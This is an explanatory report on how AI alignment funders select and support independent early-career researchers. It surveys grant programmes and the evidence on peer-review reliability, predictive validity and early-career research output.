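# How alignment funders should select and support independent early-career researchers

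## Who funds early-career alignment researchers and what a funder must decide

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with humans still able to oversee and control them. Companies, universities and non-profit laboratories do much of it. Independent researchers, who work on a grant or on savings with no employer or university directing them, also do some. Many of them are early-career, meaning they have few or no finished projects in the field, whatever their age or former profession.

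Since 2017, a small group of charitable funds has paid early-career alignment researchers to learn the subject and attempt a first piece of work. The grants are often smaller than a year's salary, but choosing recipients is still hard because applicants have little finished work to judge.

### Who applies, and for what

Applicants vary widely in experience. Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz set up, runs a programme called *Career development and transition funding*. A recent physics PhD can apply for six months to teach himself machine learning and try some projects in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model). The programme is also open to a senior engineer leaving an AI company, a final-year undergraduate heading for a master's degree and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. Most requests are for a few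 months of living costs, and others are for tuition, computing time or travel to a conference.

Applications give funders little written evidence to judge. Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a two-page CV and a transcript, and sometimes adds a short video interview.

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she won one of these grants, which paid for a master's degree in machine learning and a summer of preparation. She later co-authored StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well language models resist attempts to get round their safeguards, and then joined the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body. Coefficient Giving chose her as one of four past recipients to profile, so her case is a good example of success but isn't evidence of how often recipients succeed.

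### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For nine years the Long-Term Future Fund was the place where an independent early-career researcher could apply at any time without an introduction. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, totalling just under $35 million by EA Funds' count, an average of about $42,000 each. Grants were not especially hard to get. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, and half of those that its managers did not reject at first glance.

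The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026. Their lead, Caleb Parikh, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but warned that colleagues might not share all of them. Few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran high-volume programmes. Parikh had also come to doubt that grantmaking should be a full-time job, because he thought full-time grantmakers spend too little time near technical work to develop more than a shallow view of it. The fund had therefore relied on researchers and founders who worked for it less than half their time, and they now had other things to do that they thought were more valuable.

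The last reason matters most to anyone planning to fund individuals. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, found some grants legally awkward, including grants to individuals rather than organisations. These grants involved disproportionate time and risk, and Parikh noticed that he was narrowing the range of grants he would consider in response. A new funder will have the same problem unless it decides early who signs the contracts and who bears the liability.

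The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. This new platform uses an algorithm called the S-Process to combine rankings from several funders' evaluators. About $0.9 million went to seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The successor has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, the opposite of Parikh's bet on staffing. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, it typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, rarely gives more than $300,000 and accepts applications year-round. Individuals and training remain eligible, but EA Funds justifies the new fund by arguing that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and too few ways to start the organisations that would employ them. A physicist who wants six months of study may therefore find the new fund a slightly worse fit than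 the old one. It is too early to tell, because the fund promised its first quarterly report for the end of 2026, and Giving What We Can's donor page, *Effective Altruism Funds*, listed it as not yet evaluated.

### The other funders

Several small programmes work in the same range. Manifund, a grants platform, gives individual experts budgets to spend on their own judgement, a practice called regranting. *Where regrantors give* counts 331 such grants worth $5.1 million. In June 2026 the funding database grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million round for projects including career changes and exploratory work, with Manifund handling the payments. The database's founding post, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, argues that large institutions find it hard to evaluate a $30,000 request at a sensible cost, so independent researchers' requests fall below their threshold.

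The main alternative to a solo grant is a fellowship, a fixed-length programme that gives a cohort stipends, mentors and usually office space and computing. MATS, which pairs fellows with established researchers, is a well-known example. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) covers the programmes that take outsiders, most of which require neither a PhD nor earlier papers in machine learning. They run once or twice a year with short application windows, and applications for many of the winter cohorts had closed by October. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* falls between a solo grant and a fellowship. Applicants can ask for money, a desk, computing or all three, but those willing to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin get priority.

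Governments entered later and with larger sums. The biggest public effort is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. Nearly all the rejections therefore came at the first stage, when the Institute knew least about each applicant.

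The round was worth £27 million, or about £450,000 a project. The three awards the Institute chose to describe went to Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero and to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford, which gives some idea of the competition a newcomer faces. When the awards came out in February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round, but AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the Institute's Challenge Fund, which is for researchers at academic institutions and non-profits. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, so it would suit few people living on savings even if they were eligible.

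Large foundations move most of the money. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Coefficient Giving also has a capacity-building programme that considers small grants to individuals, as UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* notes, but the funder's typical recipient is bigger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a $36 million grant to a single safety non-profit, Redwood Research, which is slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its entire history. Grants from newer foundations also start at large amounts, as with the AI governance call in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

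| Programme | Open to | Size of a grant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai round, June 2026 | Individuals and projects; no legal entity needed | $5,000 to $50,000 | Manifund |
| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals, new organisations, new projects | $10,000 to $150,000 | EA Funds |
| UK Challenge Fund | Researchers at academic institutions and non-profits | £50,000 to £200,000 | AI Security Institute |
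| Coefficient Giving, capacity building | Individuals and organisations | About $300,000 on average | UC Santa Cruz |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | Researchers across disciplines | £50,000 to £1 million | AI Security Institute |
| Astralis call on middle powers | Researchers, writers, builders, conveners | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | Astralis Foundation |

### The money that may be coming

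Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. Many of its 5,300 employees may also become donors. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that roughly half already take part in the company's donation matching. In a widely read estimate, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the amount that AI wealth could add to intended giving at $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

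Those figures cover every charitable cause, and most of the money has not yet been allocated. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company is also committing 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, but Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives help for displaced workers as its example of how the fund could be used, and keeps the company's safety research in-house. The pledges could also lose value. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one person guessed the chance was above 10%.

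Still, even a tiny share would far exceed the old budgets, and the people closest to the matter disagree about what would then be scarce. EA Funds says it would be organisations, while *We're building grantmaking.ai* says it would be grantmakers. Parikh thinks evaluation hours are not the largest constraint, and worries more about whether anyone will notice good ideas that are currently out of favour. If either of the last two views is right, more money makes good selection more valuable, because the funder's judgement becomes the scarce resource.

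### Five terms for thinking about selection

Reliability is how closely separate reviewers agree about the same application, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1. Suppose two reviewers each pick the best five of twenty applications without conferring. Two random lists of five would share one or two names. If the reviewers' lists share no more than that, their reliability is near 0, and whether an applicant is chosen depends on who read the application.

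Predictive validity is how closely selection scores track the quality of later work. Reviewers can agree perfectly on scores that have no predictive validity. For example, if they all score applicants on how fluent their English is, and fluency has no bearing on research ability, the scores will be consistent but won't predict who does good research.

A correlation shrinks when it is measured only among people who were already selected, an effect called range restriction. If scores and later quality follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5 across all applicants, which would be a very good result, the correlation among the top tenth by score is only about 0.23, because their scores are similar and other differences dominate. A fund that checks its scores only against its own grantees will therefore underestimate its judgement.

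Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. Bryce Cai, another recipient Coefficient Giving profiles, now works full-time on biosecurity tests for AI models. He estimates that he would have moved into AI safety several months later without the grant, so its impact is those months rather than his whole career. Coefficient Giving considers counterfactual impact when selecting recipients and may turn down promising people who can get equivalent support elsewhere.

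Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will achieve little for the sake of the few that achieve a great deal. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $50,000, of which eighteen lead nowhere, one yields a decent paper, and one opens a line of research that others pursue for a decade. The funder may have spent the million dollars very well despite the low success rate.

### Two ways to be wrong

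If a funder pays someone who produces nothing, the loss is mostly the grant, plus some months of the recipient's life. The loss from rejecting someone who would have done important work has no obvious upper limit.

Funders should not necessarily say yes to nearly everyone, because the right bar depends on how many applicants just below it would do valuable work, and hardly any funder knows that rate. Suppose twenty such applicants each ask for $50,000. One would do work that the funder values at $2 million, and the others would achieve nothing. Funding all twenty costs $1 million, so the funder comes out well ahead. If only one in a hundred would succeed, the funder spends $5 million to get the same $2 million of value.

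Funders often can't tell when they have wrongly rejected an applicant, because the mistake leaves so little trace. They have a file and an overdue report for a grantee who produces nothing, but they never see the research that a rejected applicant would have done before giving up and taking another job. Some rejected applicants succeed with other support and the funder hears about them, but those rejections did little damage.

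Funders sometimes admit that such cases must exist. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its income and put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its bar for funding. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, runs an open grants round, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 awards from 654 applications. It says that many of the other 612 had great ideas, some of which the evaluators could not examine in enough depth to feel comfortable funding. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit that funds academics and independent researchers, states on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only people nominated by established experts, because it lacks evaluation capacity. Researchers without contacts are therefore not even among the applicants it rejects.

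### The decisions, in order

1. How many reviewers should read each application, and how much weight do their scores deserve?
2. What should count as evidence about a person: earlier work, credentials, references, a trial task?
3. When hundreds apply, how should the funder cut the pool to a number that people can read properly?
4. Who has the final say? It can be a committee, one person with a budget, or several evaluators whose rankings an algorithm combines.
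5. Should the funder draw lots among applicants whom the reviewers cannot tell apart?
6. How soon should an answer go out, and how much checking should come before the money does?
7. Does the applicant need only money, or also a mentor and colleagues, which a fellowship provides?
8. How large should the grant be, how long should it last, and what would earn a renewal?
9. How will the funder find out what the grants achieved? This one comes last in time but needs settling before the first application arrives, because a comparison between funded and rejected applicants requires the scores and contact details of both.

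## How far reviewers agree, and whether their scores predict good work

Most funders ask a few knowledgeable people to read and score each application. Almost all the evidence on how well this works comes from large science agencies and conferences, which handle enough submissions to compare one reviewer's scores with another's. A small alignment fund can use those results to decide how many people should read each application and how much weight to give their scores.

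### How closely separate reviewers agree

A single reviewer's score usually has a reliability of between about 0.2 and 0.35. *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2003) analysed 10,023 ratings of 2,331 proposals to the Australian Research Council, a government funder of academic research. Reliability was 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in the sciences, so only about a fifth of the variation in scores reflected differences between proposals that reviewers in general could see. The rest depended on which reviewers read which proposals.

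Recent data are similar. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29. Specialists in an applicant's subject disagreed with each other about 15% more than general panel members did, although the team had expected them to disagree less. This may be because specialists know more about the subject and so find more points to disagree on.

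Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported a bleaker result in 2018. They recruited 43 experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of biomedical research, and had them review 25 real applications using the agency's usual procedure. All 25 projects had eventually won NIH money, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision. For those nine, the reviewers saw the original, rejected version. The reviewers' scores showed no agreement. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) adds that, judging by the written critiques, each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next, but reviewers differed in how many weaknesses led them to give a poor score.

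Critics cited this result as proof that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) replied in *When zero may not be zero* that near-zero agreement is to be expected in a pool of strong applications. This is range restriction again, because strong proposals differ little from each other while reviewers' idiosyncrasies are as large as ever.

Erosheva and colleagues analysed two sets of scores that covered every application, good and bad. One set had 2,076 NIH applications, and the other had 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Single-reviewer reliability was 0.34 and 0.37, respectively. When they kept only the best-scoring 70% or so of proposals, their estimate dropped to about zero in both sets. They also showed that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, the standard method can estimate reliability at exactly zero when the true figure is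 higher.

The reply is right in principle but probably overstates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues selected the top proposals using the same scores they then checked for agreement. Some proposals reach the top because they drew generous reviewers, which makes the remaining differences between proposals look smaller than they are. In Pier's study, by contrast, NIH panels had judged the applications before the mock reviewers saw them. If quality and errors follow bell curves, choosing the top 18% of proposals by the average score of three other reviewers would cut single-reviewer reliability from 0.34 to about 0.2, still well above zero.

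A larger experiment with a similar pool suggests that the true level of agreement is still low. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used scores from 412 scientists on 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. Again, every project had eventually won funding, and half the proposals were the original versions that had failed to win it. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. Pier's estimate of zero was therefore partly due to a small sample, but reviewers do agree very little when they compare good proposals with each other.

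Reviewers agree much more readily about which applications to reject than about which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* measured how often pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They agreed 81–82% of the time on the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones, whether or not they were experts in the subject. Chance explains part of this gap, since two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one, but the gap also fits the other evidence. A funder can put a fair amount of trust in reviewers who think an application is hopeless, but much less in how they rank the good ones.

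### What more reviewers add

Averaging several reviewers helps because their idiosyncrasies partly cancel. Suppose that a share *r* of the variation in one reviewer's scores comes from the application, and the remaining 1 − *r* is peculiar to that reviewer. The average of *k* reviewers keeps the first part whole and divides the second by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which rearranges into the Spearman–Brown formula:

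R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.2, as in the Australian study, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. Ten give 0.71, and a fund would need sixteen to reach 0.8. Hesselberg and colleagues used the same formula to calculate that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers for a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". The funders were using between 3 and 5.

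The reliability of reviewers' scores affects the quality of a fund's recipients. Suppose applicants' quality follows a bell curve and the fund supports the 10% of applicants with the highest scores. If the scores measured quality perfectly, recipients would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean applicant. With imperfect scores, that average is 1.75 times the square root of the reliability.

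| Reviewers per application | Reliability if r = 0.2 | Average quality of recipients | Reliability if r = 0.34 | Average quality of recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.84 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 0.89 | 1.66 |

At *r* = 0.2, going from one reviewer to three raises the average recipient by 0.36 standard deviations. Going from three to ten raises it by a further 0.33, but takes seven more readings per application, compared with two for the first step. The first two extra reviewers therefore add the most per reading, and a fund with capacity for more readings should use it on applications near the cutoff, where they might change the decision.

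"Quality" in this calculation means the score an application would get from a very large number of similar reviewers, and that score may or may not predict good work.

### The NeurIPS experiments

The closest evidence to alignment research comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2014 the organisers sent about 10% of submitted papers to two committees that reviewed them independently. They repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports this second round.

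The two committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If they had decided at random, each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices, so the review process was better than a lottery but far from consistent. The 2014 results were nearly identical, although the conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments.

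Many of these disagreements were over borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had decided, 48% of those who answered called the paper borderline, 45% thought their own committee had been right, and 7% thought the other committee had been right. But in some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or earlier work that had done the same thing.

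These results also support the bell-curve arithmetic. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59, and each committee accepted about 23% of papers. A bell-curve model with those two numbers predicts that each committee would accept half of the papers the other accepted, which is almost exactly what happened. If a fund supports its top 10% of applicants and the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.43, the same model predicts that a second set of three reviewers would choose only about 28% of the people the first set chose.

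Reviewers' choices become more arbitrary as the bar rises. The two NeurIPS committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations. Three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, and that a somewhat less selective one would be about as consistent as the current one.

Alignment funding has become more selective in places. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of applications in its middle years, while the 2025 Astral Codex Ten round accepted 6% and the first round of the Alignment Project about 7%. Applicants who narrowly miss out in rounds this selective learn little about their ability from the rejection. A funder should tell them so and let them apply again, especially because beginners are most likely to take one rejection as a verdict on their careers.

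### Discussion, training and a small fixed group of readers

Many committees use discussion to reduce disagreement among reviewers. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this with four mock NIH panels that scored applications from the same pool. Members of each panel scored an application separately, discussed it and then scored it again. After discussion, scores varied less within panels but more between them.

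Video recordings helped explain how this happens. NIH's nine-point scale attaches an adjective to each number, but the agency leaves reviewers to decide how an "exceptional" application differs from an "outstanding" one. Panel members therefore worked out what the numbers meant as they went, often by remarking that a colleague's score didn't match his comments. The panels settled on different standards.

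Two other comparisons also suggest that discussion does little to make scores more reliable. Pier and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment that randomly split 30 reviewers into two panels to judge the same 65 applications. Discussion did not improve the reliability of their scores. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.575 before reviewers discussed the papers and read the authors' replies, and only 0.586 afterwards.

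The one apparent exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015), which found high agreement between reviewers in a large European fellowship scheme, both in their independent scores and after they met to reach a consensus. But small gaps between scores don't guarantee high reliability. Among the Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest reliability, because they gave nearly every application a similar mark. The European reviewers' scores may have been close for the same reason, since the applications were generally strong.

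Discussion is still useful for passing on facts. A reviewer who has spotted a broken proof should tell the others, who can then change their scores for a good reason. But reviewers also tend to move towards the views of whoever speaks first or seems most senior. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to score before they talk, share what they know, and then score again in private. The fund should keep both sets of scores, because a single consensus score doesn't show whether the reviewers ever agreed.

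The evidence that training helps reviewers is weak. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed 75 public health professors a short video on how to use the NIH scale, and the professors then scored more accurately and agreed with each other more. However, they were scoring summary descriptions that had a correct score on the scale, which real proposals don't have. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent Cochrane review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, which found no clear evidence that any method works.

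Stable differences between reviewers, such as being harsh or lenient, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Adjusting every reviewer's scores for these differences would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Clearer criteria and more time per application might help a little. Reviewers assigned to read an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members.

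Having the same few people read every proposal may improve agreement more. The Australian Research Council normally sent proposals to thousands of assessors, each of whom saw only one or a few. In 1997 it tried having a small number of senior academics read every proposal in their subject. *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2006) compared this trial, in psychology and education, with the previous year's ordinary system. Reliability rose from 0.48 to 0.64 for ratings of the project and from 0.57 to 0.88 for ratings of the researcher. The new system was also quicker and cheaper.

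The comparison wasn't randomised, and it set two subjects in one year against all subjects in another, so some of the improvement may have other causes. But it makes sense that someone who has read 80 proposals has a better idea of what an average one looks like than someone who has read two. A small alignment fund can easily copy this arrangement. Three people who each read every application will probably serve it better than thirty outside experts who each read a tenth of them.

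### Whether scores predict good work

Agreement among reviewers is useful only if what they agree on matters later. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 with the papers' citations seven years later. They found no meaningful relationship among the 414 accepted papers, where the correlation was 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

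Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best. The accepted papers all had high scores, and this narrow range must account for some of the difference. But even among the rejected papers, the correlation was a weak 0.22, and the reviewers had finished papers to judge. A plan for six months of self-study gives a reviewer far less to go on.

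The best evidence that reviewers have some ability to predict good work comes from a 2015 paper by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which Science in the Classroom reprints with explanatory notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?* Li and Agha studied 137,215 NIH project grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared each application's score with the publications, citations and patents that later came from the grant.

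Among grants that the same kind of panel reviewed in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 20% fewer citations. To check how much of this came from reviewers rewarding famous applicants, Li and Agha adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution, among other things. The gap narrowed only to 15%, so reviewers had apparently learnt something from the proposals that they could not have learnt from a CV.

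Scores best predicted exceptional work, which should interest hits-based funders. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. The relationship was also steepest among the best-scoring applications. NeurIPS showed the opposite pattern, and the difference between a journal-length grant proposal and a conference paper doesn't obviously explain why.

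Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, thought the original analysis was too easy a test of the scores because it included grants whose scores would have ruled out funding in a more competitive year. They reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that had ranked in the top 20% of applications, since NIH must actually choose among those.

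Within that group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Their AUC for identifying grants with above-median citations was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Only grants in the top two percentiles or so clearly stood out, and Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH might as well draw lots among the top 20%.

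The two analyses are more compatible than their titles suggest. The average grant in the full data gathered 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations, but the standard deviation was 574. A difference of 43 is easy to detect across a hundred thousand grants, and it is worthwhile if an agency can gain it on every grant. Between any two grants, though, it is almost impossible to distinguish from the effects of everything else that influences how research turns out.

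A fund that makes 40 grants a year should expect good scores to improve its portfolio slightly on average, but many individual rankings to be wrong. It would be a mistake to choose an applicant who scored 7.4 over one who scored 7.2 on those scores alone. A unanimous and unusually enthusiastic verdict may deserve more weight, given how well the NIH applications with the very best scores did.

Neither analysis can show what happened to the applicants NIH turned down, because both cover only funded grants. Scores might look much more useful across all applicants, since restricting the range of scores tends to weaken their correlation with outcomes. Citations are also a poor measure of what an alignment funder wants. A grant can be worth the money without producing any citations if it leads to a negative result that saves others a year of work, or if the recipient learns that research doesn't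 suit them.

About 1% of the grants in the NIH data had scores in the worse half of all applications, and staff had presumably funded them as exceptions. Li and Agha found that these grants did better than their scores would have predicted, which suggests that staff judgement can add something to panel scores. Staff rarely made such exceptions, so this doesn't show that they would have chosen as well if they had overruled the panels often.

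### Whether reviewers mark down novel proposals

Many scientists suspect that review panels prefer low-risk projects. This matters a great deal in alignment, because nobody has established which approaches will work and a funder may want to pay for several that most experts doubt.

NIH grants with better review scores produced more top 0.1% papers, which is some evidence that panels don't penalise the risky proposals that lead to breakthroughs. But the data exclude unusual proposals that panels rejected. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential applications, though they inferred this from funded grants.

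Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues ran a grant round at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 pairings. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The experiment did not establish whether the novel proposals deserved their lower scores, because it did not compare novelty with how the research turned out.

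Novel work can lose out even when reviewers have no bias against it, because they find it hard to agree on its merits. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers were especially inconsistent about a proposal's significance and innovation. For significance, a fund would need around 20 reviewers to reach a reliability of even 0.5. An unusual proposal is therefore likely to get scattered scores, and whether it gets funded depends on how the fund combines them. If one proposal gets 9, 9 and 3 out of ten and another gets 7, 7 and 7, their averages are equal, but a committee that lets any member veto a grant will fund only the second.

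Asking reviewers a separate question about potential may help. In 2014 NeurIPS asked reviewers to mark papers that were different enough to have a major impact, even if the papers had flaws. Among accepted papers, this mark correlated with later citations at 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the main quality score. The two committees agreed on it only weakly, at 0.27, so one reviewer's excitement is weak evidence. Still, an overall score tends to hide this information, and asking for it takes almost no effort.

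### When reviewers know the applicants

All of these results come from large fields where a reviewer has often never met the applicant, and in the NIH experiments the researchers changed the applicants' names. In alignment, however, a reviewer may have taught the applicant on a fellowship, shared an office with her or heard about her from a friend. This knowledge could be very valuable when the written application is only a few hundred words long, but it also makes agreement between reviewers harder to interpret.

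Reviewers in the NIH experiment agreed most when scoring the investigator. With three reviewers, reliability on that criterion was about 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the overall score. Forscher and colleagues suspected that reviewers were counting publications and earlier grants, which anyone can do consistently whether or not the count predicts good research. Early-career applicants have few publications or grants, so reviewers may rely on reputation instead.

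The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, so it misleads when an applicant's reputation influences them all. Suppose a fifth of the variation in each reviewer's score reflects the applicant's quality, another fifth reflects gossip that every reviewer has heard and that is unrelated to quality, and the rest is peculiar to the reviewer. Any two reviewers' scores would then correlate at 0.4, twice the Australian figure, and the average of ten would seem to have an excellent reliability of 0.87. Yet quality would account for only 43% of the variation in that average, and for no more than 50% even with a thousand reviewers.

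The Australian research shows that status can affect scores in this way, as proposals from more prestigious universities received higher ratings. In the social sciences and humanities, an Australian university's prestige influenced Australian assessors significantly more than overseas assessors, who presumably knew less about the universities' relative standing. Some of the extra credit may have been deserved, but the contrast suggests that an alignment fund should have at least one reader from outside the applicant's circle score the application before hearing what the others think of the person.

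Personal ties are a more serious problem. The Australian Research Council used to let applicants nominate some of their own assessors. Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2008), in *Improving the peer-review process for grant applications*, reported that these assessors' ratings were inflated, unreliable and invalid, and that this was the only major systematic bias they found. A mentor who reviews a former student's application is in much the same position. The fund can still ask the mentor what the student did and how much help the student needed, but it should not average the mentor's score with the others.

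In a small field, reviewers are also more likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence argued that if reviewers are bound to make errors, it is better for the errors to vary than for every committee to reject the same kind of paper. A researcher with an unfashionable idea can recover from one unlucky rejection if the next funder forms its own opinion, but if five alignment funders all consult the same dozen people, she has in effect been reviewed only once.

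Reliability in alignment funding could be higher or lower than at NIH. Short applications from people with short records should make it lower, but the applicants range from undergraduates to professors, and reviewers agree more when applicants differ widely. A fund can easily find out by having two people separately score the same 100 applications, chosen at random from the whole pool rather than from the finalists. The correlation between their scores would give the single-reviewer reliability to within about 0.2 either way. If the reliability were 0.2, the fund would gain a lot from a third reader. If it were 0.5, a single reader would already choose slightly better than three readers would at 0.2, unless the two scorers agreed only because they had heard the same gossip about the applicants.

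## What predicts an early-career researcher's output

Funders decide what information reviewers get about each applicant. Papers, grades, references, interviews and trial tasks all take time, and some predict good work much better than others. Most of the evidence for this comes from PhD students and ordinary employees rather than people working alone on a grant.

Many of the studies follow only people who were admitted, so range restriction makes signals look less predictive than they are. Many also count a degree or a job as success, and the people who award degrees and jobs often look at the same signals. A signal can therefore predict who gets a degree or job without predicting who does good research.

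### Early papers

A finished paper is the most direct evidence that someone can do research, but two or three papers are a limited basis for judging their author. In a 2016 study of citations over scientists' careers, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. If someone writes 20 papers in total, the chance that the most-cited one is among the first three is 15%.

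Some scientists nevertheless get more citations than others on paper after paper. Sinatra's team explained both facts with the Q-model, which *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) sets out in terms of productivity, a personal factor and luck:

1. Every paper draws a luck value, *p*, from a distribution that is the same for all scientists.
2. Every scientist has a personal factor, *Q*, which stays constant for a whole career.
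3. A paper's citations, *c*, equal *Q* × *p*. If two papers are equally lucky, an author with a *Q* of 2 gets twice the citations of an author with a *Q* of 1.
4. Because *Q* never changes, a scientist's best paper is simply the luckiest one, and it can come at any point. People who write more papers get more draws, so their best paper tends to be better.

Estimating someone's *Q* starts with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: log *c* = log *Q* + log *p*. The average of log *c* over the person's papers is log *Q* plus the person's average luck. Subtracting μ, the average luck of papers in general, gives the formula in *Author Impact* (2020):

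Q = e^(average of log c − μ)

This works well for someone with many papers, because good and bad luck roughly cancel, but with two or three papers they may not. Suppose the natural logarithm of luck has a standard deviation of 1 and the natural logarithm of *Q* has a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher one standard deviation above average in *Q* would then get about 1.6 times the usual citations, while a paper one standard deviation above average in luck would get about 2.7 times as many as usual.

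With these numbers, *Q* accounts for a fifth of the variation in a single paper's citations. One paper is therefore about as reliable a guide to its author as one Australian reviewer was to a proposal, and three papers have a reliability of only 0.43 by the Spearman–Brown formula. If a funder compares an average scientist with one whose *Q* is a standard deviation higher, the average scientist will look better 27% of the time when each has three papers and 6% of the time when each has 20.

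Real applicants are harder to assess than this because their papers may be only a few months old, with hardly any citations yet. Most papers also have several authors, and if a supervisor chose the question and rewrote the draft, the citations partly measure the supervisor's *Q*.

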